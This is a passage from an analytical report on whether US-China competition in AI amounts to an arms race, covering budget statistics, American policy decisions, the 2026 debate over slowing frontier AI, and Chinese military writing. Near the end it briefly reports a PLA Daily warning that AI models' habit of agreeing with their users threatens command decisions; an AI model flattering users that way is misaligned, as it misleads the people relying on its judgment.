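A failure to find a reaction is also hard to interpret. John Williams and Michael McGinnis pointed out in *Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race* (1988) that governments try to anticipate each other. If American officials correctly expect a Soviet increase and raise their own budget in the same year, a test that looks for a response a year later will find nothing. McNamara similarly claimed that planners react to what a rival might build. Total spending can hide reactions too. When the United States answered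 Soviet missiles with extra warheads, it could pay for them by cutting something else.

Similar trends in two countries' defence spending are very little evidence that the countries are reacting to each other. If both economies grow at 3 percent a year, both governments can raise defence spending by 3 percent independently, and the two budgets will be almost perfectly correlated. In 1974, Clive Granger and Paul Newbold applied a standard test to pairs of unrelated series, each of which moved at random from its last value, and wrongly found a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. Researchers now usually compare yearly changes or use methods designed for series that drift, but a war or crisis can still move both budgets at once.

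Another problem is that most researchers relied on the CIA's estimates of Soviet defence spending, because few people believed the budget that Soviet leaders published. CIA analysts counted Soviet forces and estimated what each part cost. In 1976 they roughly doubled their estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, mainly because they had learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than they had thought. A researcher could mistake this revision for a surge in Soviet spending, even though the number of weapons had not doubled.

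This flaw partly helps the American half of the test, because American officials were reacting to the CIA's estimates and not to the true figures. But it seriously weakens the Soviet half. Forces change slowly from year to year, so a spending estimate based on them tends to be smooth and may make Soviet budgets look more driven by inertia than they were.

The evidence on whether arms races lead to war is also mixed. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, early studies linked rapid arming with war, but later ones found the link only for some kinds of race. One of these later studies, by Susan Sample in 1997, found that conflict was no more likely in nuclear build-ups or in races between bitter rivals.

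### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Nobody can yet run such a test on AI, because no two countries publish comparable spending figures. Even the Pentagon's own categories change. It requested $841 million for AI in fiscal year 2021 and $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, but the second figure includes drones and other vehicles, so the two can't be compared directly. CSET's estimate of PLA spending on AI covers only public contracts from a single year.

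Most of the money is also civilian, so analysts would have to decide how much to count as military. Spending is a poor guide to capability when prices are falling quickly, since a country can pay less and get a better model. There are also too few years of data. Annual figures from 2017, when China published its national AI plan, to 2026 would give only nine yearly changes from which to estimate the three unknowns in a simple version of Richardson's equation.

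In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that military AI did not fit the usual scholarly definition of an arms race, in which rivals compete by building up their forces or military spending unusually fast. Military AI took up only a small share of defence budgets. The $841 million for AI in the Pentagon's budget request that year was about 0.12 percent of the total, and even eight times as much would have been under 1 percent. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to computers or electricity than to battleships, so armed forces adopt it for many purposes and not only to match a rival.

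Scharre's argument about spending is dated, since the Pentagon now asks for far more money for autonomous systems. A definition based on budgets also fits the battleship race before 1914 better than a contest to invent something first, because two countries could race to build a new kind of AI while spending very little on weapons. He also warned that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to field AI before testing it properly, which is the danger in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu.

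Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are yet in that second kind of race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they take repeated American decisions to loosen controls on advanced chips as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who holds that American-linked people and organisations created and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. However, secrecy is weak evidence either way, because outsiders would struggle to see a race that both governments were hiding.

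## How American AI policy responded to the assessments

AI spending data cover too few years for the statistical tests that researchers ran on Cold War budgets, so the best way to look for an effect on American policy is to examine one decision at a time. For each decision, it matters whether an official assessment came first, whether officials cited it, and, hardest to establish, whether they would have made the same decision without it.

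The decisions also have different effects on China. American drones and models might prompt Beijing to try to match them, while chip controls hold back China's own work. Spending on intelligence does neither directly, though it may change the next estimate.

| Decision | Main effect | Earlier official assessment | Reason officials gave | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Speed up American work | Its report was one | China could take the lead within a decade | China's public AI plan of 2017 |
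| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Slow China's | Yes | China's military modernisation and surveillance | Chinese advances in chips and supercomputers |
| Replicator, August 2023 | Speed up American work | Yes, on ships and missiles | China's greater numbers | The war in Ukraine |
| "Manhattan Project-like" proposal, November 2024 | Speed up American work | It appeared in one | The need to reach AGI first | Progress at American AI companies |
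| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly speed up American work | Yes | A race for global dominance | A campaign promise and requests from industry |
| GenAI.mil, December 2025 | Speed up American work | Yes, on a different use of AI | A presidential directive | Years of slow progress at the Pentagon |

### From a commission to chip controls

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, a year after China published its national AI plan. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era and that China could overtake it within a decade if trends continued. They asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached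 $32 billion in 2026. Congress adopted several of their proposals for reorganising government but approved far less money than they had asked for.

The commission had more success with chips. It recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking, partly by persuading Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of the necessary machines. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference held by the organisation Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

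This is the clearest case of a published assessment influencing a decision, but there were other reasons for the controls. The department had already blacklisted Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021, linking them to weapons research. In July 2022 outside analysts reported that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, which were more advanced than many had expected. When the department announced the controls, one of its officials cited China's surveillance of its own citizens, its military modernisation and its published aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. The commission probably influenced the design of the controls, especially their focus on equipment, while Chinese advances made them seem urgent.

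The Replicator initiative had less to do with Chinese AI. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced it in August 2023, saying the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon's China reports had counted the ships and missiles for years, so the policy did follow an assessment, but one of conventional forces. AI was part of the American response to those forces. The war in Ukraine had also shown what cheap drones could do, and that might have been reason enough for Replicator.

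In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AI its top recommendation, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI suppliers the highest priority rating for scarce materials. The Manhattan Project began with a fear that Germany was building a bomb. The commission offered much less evidence that China's government had a comparable programme for AGI, although Chinese companies were working on advanced models.

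Congress did not create such a programme in the defence act it passed a year later. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The programme proposed earlier had also been compared to the Manhattan Project, but its goal was to reach AGI before China.

### The Action Plan and GenAI.mil

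Trump ordered work on the AI Action Plan in his first week back in office. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he had just revoked Biden's directive on AI oversight, and that he told his agencies to plan how to sustain American dominance in AI. The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024. The direction of policy was therefore settled six months before DeepSeek released its R1 model, the event that did most to alarm Americans about Chinese AI.

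America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, said the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI but gave no estimate of how close China was. American companies wanted many of its proposals, such as fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres, regardless of what China did. The plan also called for tighter enforcement of chip export controls. The case for those controls depends more on claims about China, because there would be little reason to restrict sales to a country that posed no threat.

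GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes a service for jobs such as writing documents and doing research, authorised for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon publicised it with posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, but some employees at first suspected that a pop-up invitation to use it was a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025).

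The launch came two weeks before the Pentagon released its 2025 China report, so the report's publication cannot have prompted it, though officials may have seen drafts. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, officials wrote in the 2024 edition that language models could help the PLA produce convincing fake content by making up for its lack of staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough. Giving American employees a tool for drafting documents does little to counter such content.

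Officials gave domestic reasons for launching GenAI.mil. The launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, described building an "AI-first" workforce (Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, 2025). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had had "very little to show" on AI for five years (DefenseScoop, 2025). The rollout also followed a July directive from Trump, according to *War Department Launches New GenAI.mil Platform With Google's Gemini For Government* (Dallas Express, 2025). Claims about China may have had an indirect influence, since the administration's AI policy that summer repeatedly referred to a race. But the Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and its large office workforce would probably have wanted a chatbot in 2025 even without a Chinese threat.

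### Paying for more assessments

The American government has sought more information about foreign AI several times. In the 2018 defence act that created the AI commission, Congress also asked the Pentagon to compare American and rival abilities in key technologies, including AI. In October 2024 Biden told the intelligence agencies to treat foreign operations against American AI companies as a top priority. The defence act of December 2025 created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, including AGI, whose work covers the threat from adversaries' use of it.

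The Action Plan goes further by tying assessment to a response. It directs the Pentagon and ODNI to regularly compare how far American, competing and hostile security services have adopted AI, and to adjust American adoption accordingly. This instruction puts the second link of the feedback loop in writing, and resembles the term in Richardson's equations for how strongly a country reacts to its rival. It does not require officials to speed up adoption, since an assessment might show that the PLA was struggling. But officials would need unusual confidence to slow American adoption for that reason, and outsiders may never see the comparisons.

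Better intelligence can also stop an unnecessary arms build-up, as satellite photographs did when they helped to end fears of a missile gap. For AI, this depends on what officials ask analysts to find. A study of how many PLA units actually use language models could lower the estimate of the threat, while a search for foreign laboratories close to a breakthrough will mostly produce warnings.

### China in the debate about slowing down

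According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to develop ways to pace AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

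The next day, Trump downplayed the need to check AI development, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He put the American lead at roughly a year (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*), which is longer than CAISI's estimates of six to eight months. He gave no source for that figure in the reported remarks.

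Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given warnings that supported this argument. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports the one he gave in June. He cited China's willingness to discuss AI at all as evidence that America led, according to *美财长大放厥词* (观察者网, 2026). This is weak evidence, since a country that was ahead might also want to discuss the risks. In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) connects such warnings with the administration's case against limiting data centres, which many communities opposed over electricity prices, water use and noise.

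Amodei wanted to slow down, but *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", because China might then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In that passage he cites Bessent but no intelligence estimate. The Pentagon's assessment of the drones at Zhuhai was less alarming, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because he was writing about future systems.

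Amodei concluded that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led. Suppose they lead by eight months and work at half speed while China keeps its normal pace. The lead then lasts 16 months, during which they make eight months of progress. At 80 percent of normal speed, it lasts 40 months, during which they make 32 months of progress. Either way, they end up eight months behind their original schedule. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so on CAISI's figures the lead alone would not give them enough time. This helps explain why he also wanted tighter chip controls, to lengthen the lead, and an eventual agreement with China.

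If Chinese models have kept close to American ones mainly through distillation, slower American work would slow China too, and American companies could safely give up more time. Officials have accused China of distillation, and that accusation is therefore also an argument for slowing down.

Others used the short lead to argue for going further than Amodei. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the United States should therefore pause its AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*,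 drew the opposite conclusion and sided with Trump. They disagree less about how far behind China is than about whether it would accept a deal and how dangerous the technology is, neither of which tests of Chinese models can settle.

Some participants deny that safety and speed conflict much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rough guess that further rules, including outside audits and checks on where chips are, might cost developers another 1 percent. Bauschard accepts that America should keep up with China but asks what a lead in AI would consist of, since one country might have the best model while the other had more robots and factories. He also cites a warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan if they believed American companies were close to AGI. If so, a larger American lead could cause the conflict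 it was meant to prevent.

Most of the people making these claims had something to gain. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning trying to use rules to hold back newer rivals, and said AI companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyber attack. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a slowdown or stricter export controls would affect.

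Amodei kept the same position on China in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself but rejected a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside his company. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. This may give the proposals a better chance.

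The administration has been willing to hold back American models for other reasons. In June 2026 it put an immediate security worry above staying ahead of China and banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export control law because there was no law specific to AI safety.

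### Late warnings or ready-made plans

The strongest argument that the United States acted on warnings too late is its record on chip controls. The AI commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, but the United States imposed them 19 months later, and Japan and the Netherlands did not follow until the summer of 2023. The first American rules also let Nvidia sell China a modified chip, the H800, until officials closed the gap in October 2023. An earlier or tighter rule could have kept DeepSeek from getting the H800s that SemiAnalysis believed it had.

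Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough". He had worked on technology policy in that administration, so he was partly criticising his own record, but he was testifying for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, argue more broadly that the American security establishment keeps underestimating its adversaries. CAISI's tests give this view some support, because they showed that Chinese models had come within months of American ones.

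The opposing case is that the conclusions came before the evidence. On 6 January 2025, Amodei and a co-author called in The Wall Street Journal for strong export controls to preserve the American lead (Amodei, 2025). Two weeks later DeepSeek released R1, which suggested that the lead was smaller than many people had thought, and Amodei said the controls were now "even more existentially important" (ChinaTalk). Anthropic's May 2026 paper on two possible futures for 2028 again argued for controls, this time stressing the large American lead in computing power. The Decoder reports that the paper cited an analysis giving Huawei only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

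Someone can honestly recommend the same policy whether China is close or far behind, because controls could be worthwhile either way, to protect a large lead or to keep a small one from vanishing. But such a recommendation does not depend on the estimate of China's position. Neither did the Action Plan's deregulation, which Republicans had promised before they saw R1.

The chip controls are harder to explain as a favour to industry, because they cost American companies sales and Nvidia fought them. Assessments have not kept the controls in place either. The Pentagon's 2025 report described a shortage of advanced processors in China, which the controls were meant to create. But in the month it came out, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than any it could legally sell there at the time.

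## How China responded

China's government publishes no annual report on American forces comparable to the Pentagon's report on China. Outsiders have to learn what Chinese officials think of American AI from military journals, the PLA's newspaper, ministry briefings and state media. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the PLA's intelligence staff presumably also send leaders secret assessments.

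*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is the broadest study of the journals. It covers 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, all with the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, engineers, analysts and academics at military institutes, universities and companies. They wrote about Russia, Israel, Japan and others, but the United States was both their standard of comparison and their model. They generally thought that China had to catch up, and some described its military AI as "relatively lagging behind". In 2021, by contrast, the American AI commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI.

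Both sides may have been sincere, but engineers who want research money have the same reason as an air force to describe a rival as ahead. Searching titles for "intelligent" also tends to find enthusiasts. Only a few authors urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, for example, wrote in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a CSET review of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI. They feared that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems and leave China less time to respond to an attack. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and deployments. CSET compared their worries to the Cold War missile gap.

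Much of the material in these articles came from Americans. Several PLA authors studied Deep Green, a DARPA project from the mid-2000s to build software that would predict the course of a battle and suggest options to commanders. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found that 132 of about 370 articles on military theory in PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, mentioned military AI in 2023. Some based their arguments on the abilities of ChatGPT, an American product, and the argument that AI might surpass most commanders relied partly on ChatGPT's score on the American bar exam. China Daily also relied mainly on American sources for its October 2026 article on the narrowing gap between the two countries' models.

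### The Third Offset, AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset strategy in November 2014, a plan to regain a military advantage through new technology, including learning systems, autonomous weapons and closer teamwork between people and machines. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the PLA specialist Elsa Kania found that Chinese military researchers had tracked the strategy closely. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology and feared that AI would open another "generational gap" with American forces.

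AlphaGo made an even stronger impression. The program, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The PLA held high-level seminars about the match, and its Joint Staff Department concluded that AI had "tremendous potential" in military command. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might leave it no time to do so.

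| Date | United States and AlphaGo | China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | | Xi Jinping urges the PLA to innovate |
| November 2014 | Third Offset announced | |
| May 2015 | | Made in China 2025 promotes robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| May 2016 | | Three-year plan for AI industry |
| October 2016 | White House publishes two AI reports | |
| April 2017 | Project Maven starts | |
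| July 2017 | | National AI plan |
| October 2017 | | Xi calls for faster military "intelligentization" |

The timing is consistent with American influence on the 2017 plan. In a later paper for the Hoover Institution, Kania wrote that AlphaGo had "catalyzed to some extent" the Chinese government's decision to give AI strong support, and that early American steps towards a national strategy had apparently increased its fear of falling behind. Many Chinese strategists read the two White House reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national priority. Some foreign analysts found that China's plan closely resembled the American documents, from its main aims to its detailed recommendations.

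This is good evidence that American publications can shape Chinese policy. But the White House reports were mainly about American research, not China's abilities. Beijing also had its own reasons. It was already promoting robotics in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee, and that year the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu began campaigning for a national "China Brain" programme. Kania thought later government policies might partly reflect such lobbying.

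The Third Offset is the closest thing in AI to the full feedback loop. American defence leaders adopted it because they feared that China and Russia were becoming near equals, and Kania concluded that it then "intensified" the PLA's search for new technology. She also attributed the PLA's interest in using machine learning for electronic warfare partly to concern about American work on it.

Two things weaken the case. Hagel and his colleagues could read classified estimates, so they would have known about China's progress even if the Pentagon had published nothing. Xi had also told the PLA to pursue military innovation about three months before Hagel's announcement, so the American strategy can at most have strengthened an existing policy.

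Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, probably had little influence on China's national AI plan. The plan followed only three months later, and Chinese officials had been preparing national AI programmes since the previous year. Chinese military writers took up "algorithmic warfare", the Pentagon's name for the team behind Maven, and some came to expect that an advantage in algorithms would decide future wars. China's influence on Maven is clearer. The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), an interview with a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, discusses how the rise of China's armed forces shaped the American effort.

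### Replies to the Pentagon

China's defence ministry objected to the Pentagon's China reports in nearly the same words two years running, although the two editions differed considerably in tone. In December 2024 the ministry's spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition" to that year's edition and accused it of exaggerating the Chinese threat, as Hayley Wong reported in the South China Morning Post. A year later Zhang expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the next edition and made the same accusation, according to El Ciudadano's *China Strongly Rejects U.S. Defense Report, Accusing It of Exaggerating ‘Military Threat’*.

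Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied to the 2025 edition too. Asked about its claim that China was trying to weaken ties between the United States and India, he said the Pentagon wanted a "pretext for the US to maintain its military supremacy" (Editorji's *China hits out at Pentagon report alleging bid to weaken US-India ties* (2025)). On China's missile silos, he avoided the details and said China "does not engage in any nuclear arms race with any country", according to The Edge Singapore. In June 2026 another ministry spokesman repeated the general position that China's military development does not target any country (People's Daily's *China's military development targets no country* (2026)).

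Chinese commentators read the 2025 edition more closely than these statements suggest. Within two days of its release, a Shanghai government website published *How to view the contradictory narrative in the Pentagon's report* (2025), which contrasted the report's passages on China's "historic military buildup" with its promises of better relations. Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao complained in *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon* (China Daily, 2025) that the report had no table of contents and that some of its information was out of date.

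No known change in a Chinese AI programme can be traced to any of these reports. This is only weak evidence that the reports had no effect, because the Pentagon has published one nearly every year since 2000, leaving few years without a report for comparison. The spokesmen's replies also take little effort and don't commit the PLA to anything. The Soviet government responded similarly to *Soviet Military Power* by publishing a booklet of its own.

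The Pentagon's annual estimates of China's nuclear warheads allow a rough check. The Pentagon had reported that China was adding about 100 warheads a year from 2020, but its 2025 report put the total in the low 600s, about the same as the year before. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested that Beijing "may currently perceive a reduced existential threat from the United States" compared with around 2021, and so feel less need to build at full speed (quoted in *Pentagon says China’s nuclear warhead growth slows, commits to stabilizing tensions*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

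If Zhao is right, Chinese leaders do adjust their forces to the threat they perceive, as the fourth link of the feedback loop requires. But the Pentagon's reports can't easily explain the slowdown. Production slowed before the Pentagon softened its language in December 2025, while officials were still calling China the "pacing challenge". Another explanation Zhao offered is that leaders may have put internal reform first after a corruption scandal in the PLA Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles. The slowdown may not last. The Pentagon still expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, which would require adding roughly 65 to 80 a year.

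### Other reasons to build

The PLA would want AI for a war over Taiwan even if Washington had never published an assessment. In 2024 it tested "essential components" of its options for an invasion, including strikes on American forces in the Pacific and ways to block ports, according to the Pentagon report as quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). Such a campaign would depend on finding and hitting moving ships quickly, and many armed forces want AI for that job. This motive is partly a reaction to American ships and aircraft near Taiwan, but not to American assessments.

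The war in Ukraine, which began in 2022, gave every large army a reason to buy cheap drones and the software to guide them. It may explain some of the PLA's later interest in drones, though it came too late to explain China's decisions of 2017. Takagi counted 27 articles in PLA Daily in 2023 about using AI in uncrewed weapons. American forces drew similar lessons from Ukraine, so the two countries could have bought more drones at the same time without reacting to each other.

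Economic growth is probably the largest reason for China's civilian AI effort. The 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang introduced the "AI Plus" initiative to develop what he called new quality productive forces, as Walker Robinson of the American Foreign Policy Council recounts. China's policy of military-civil fusion lets the PLA draw on civilian AI work, so a policy meant to raise productivity can also produce military technology.

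Kyle Chan similarly argues in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, while Chinese companies compete to make AI efficient, spread its use and build it into physical products. He attributes the Chinese companies' focus to constraints on the country's industry and to the government's priorities. On this view, Americans who judge China only by how far it is behind the best language model are measuring it in a race that is not its main concern.

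*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) interprets some of the same activity differently. It describes Chinese work on robots, drones and vehicles as a path to artificial general intelligence, through machines that interact with the physical world. Both accounts can be partly true, since a company may build a robot to sell to factories while its researchers hope to learn about general intelligence. But the two accounts would lead an American official to different conclusions about whether China is racing.

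The strongest case that the United States influenced China's plans concerns chip controls. These controls, which the AI commission's published report had helped to shape, gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips and get more out of weaker ones. But China had wanted to make more of its own chips for years before 2022, and the controls also slowed this work. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, based on PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, found that the PLA was still looking for advanced chips designed in the United States.

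Party politics affects what officers write and possibly what they buy. Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times at the Communist Party congress in October 2022, and the articles that Takagi counted came out the following year. An officer who praises AI after the leader has endorsed it may be showing loyalty more than fear of the Americans. Kania expected that the PLA's services might also use the slogan to compete for money. She also suggested that AI might appeal to commanders who distrust their subordinates and hope it would let them keep more decisions in their own hands.

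Corruption can slow programmes down. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists the widespread removal of generals and admirals among the Pentagon's main findings. If a purge delays an AI project, outsiders who see only the delay might mistake it for restraint.

### Caution and talks

Chinese military writers also discuss the dangers of AI. Bresnick found many experts who worried that unreliable systems could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack their own side. The South China Morning Post reported that a June 2026 article in PLA Daily called AI models' habit of agreeing with their users a "severe threat" to command decisions. These writers may want better AI rather than less of it, but better testing takes time, and a military trying only to finish first would be tempted to skip it.

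The two governments have begun to talk about these risks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. American agencies had issued their advisory on distillation the same month, so a hostile public assessment did not rule out talks.

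Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

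These talks show that Beijing has responded to competition in AI with diplomacy as well as new programmes, but not yet that it will build less. A promise to keep people in charge of decisions limits how an army uses AI, but not how capable the AI may be. It would also be difficult to check, because an inspector could see an officer at a screen without knowing whether the officer ever overruled the software.

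### The records that are closed

Outsiders can't see the drafts of the 2017 AI plan, Chinese intelligence assessments of American AI, a yearly budget for the PLA's work on AI, or the minutes of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. Bresnick notes that the PLA has never published official guidance on what intelligentized warfare involves. In testimony published by CNAS (2024), the China specialist Jacob Stokes said that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Experts told Euronews much the same in June 2026, even though the PLA had shown drones and robot dogs in public (*'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026)).

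China has restricted access to some military sources that used to be public. Morris (2026) reports in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that the authoritative journal China Military Science appears to be no longer publicly available, and that the PLA has cut off access to its air force and navy newspapers. The PLA's main textbook on how to fight a campaign dates from 2006. The Central Military Commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in November 2020, but the PLA has not released the full text. In February 2025, the Chinese government also restricted what people may publish online about weapons tests, exercises and military units.

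These gaps make the fourth link impossible to confirm or rule out. Nobody outside the Chinese system can say whether a leader who approved an AI programme had an American assessment in mind, or would have approved the same programme without it. Without yearly spending figures, researchers can't check whether PLA investment in AI rose after a particular American report. The journal articles can't settle the question either, because their authors may have had no influence on decisions, and Bresnick doesn't claim that those in his sample did. He also warns that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove entire publications. CSET's sample ends in 2020, those of Bresnick and *The US Factor* in 2022, and Takagi's in 2023, so none of them covers Chinese reactions to the American AI Action Plan or the 2025 China report.

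Chinese secrecy can also make American estimates more alarming. Morris argues that when American officials lack information about the PLA, they assume it has the worst intentions. In wargames he has seen colleagues playing China propose attacks on Japanese or Philippine civilians, or even a nuclear first strike, early in a conflict. He considers such moves contrary to China's past behaviour and the PLA's textbooks. He wants the American government to resume publishing translations of foreign military writing, as it once did through the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. But he puts most of the blame on the PLA for withholding its texts, and doubts that new texts would necessarily ease the security dilemma.
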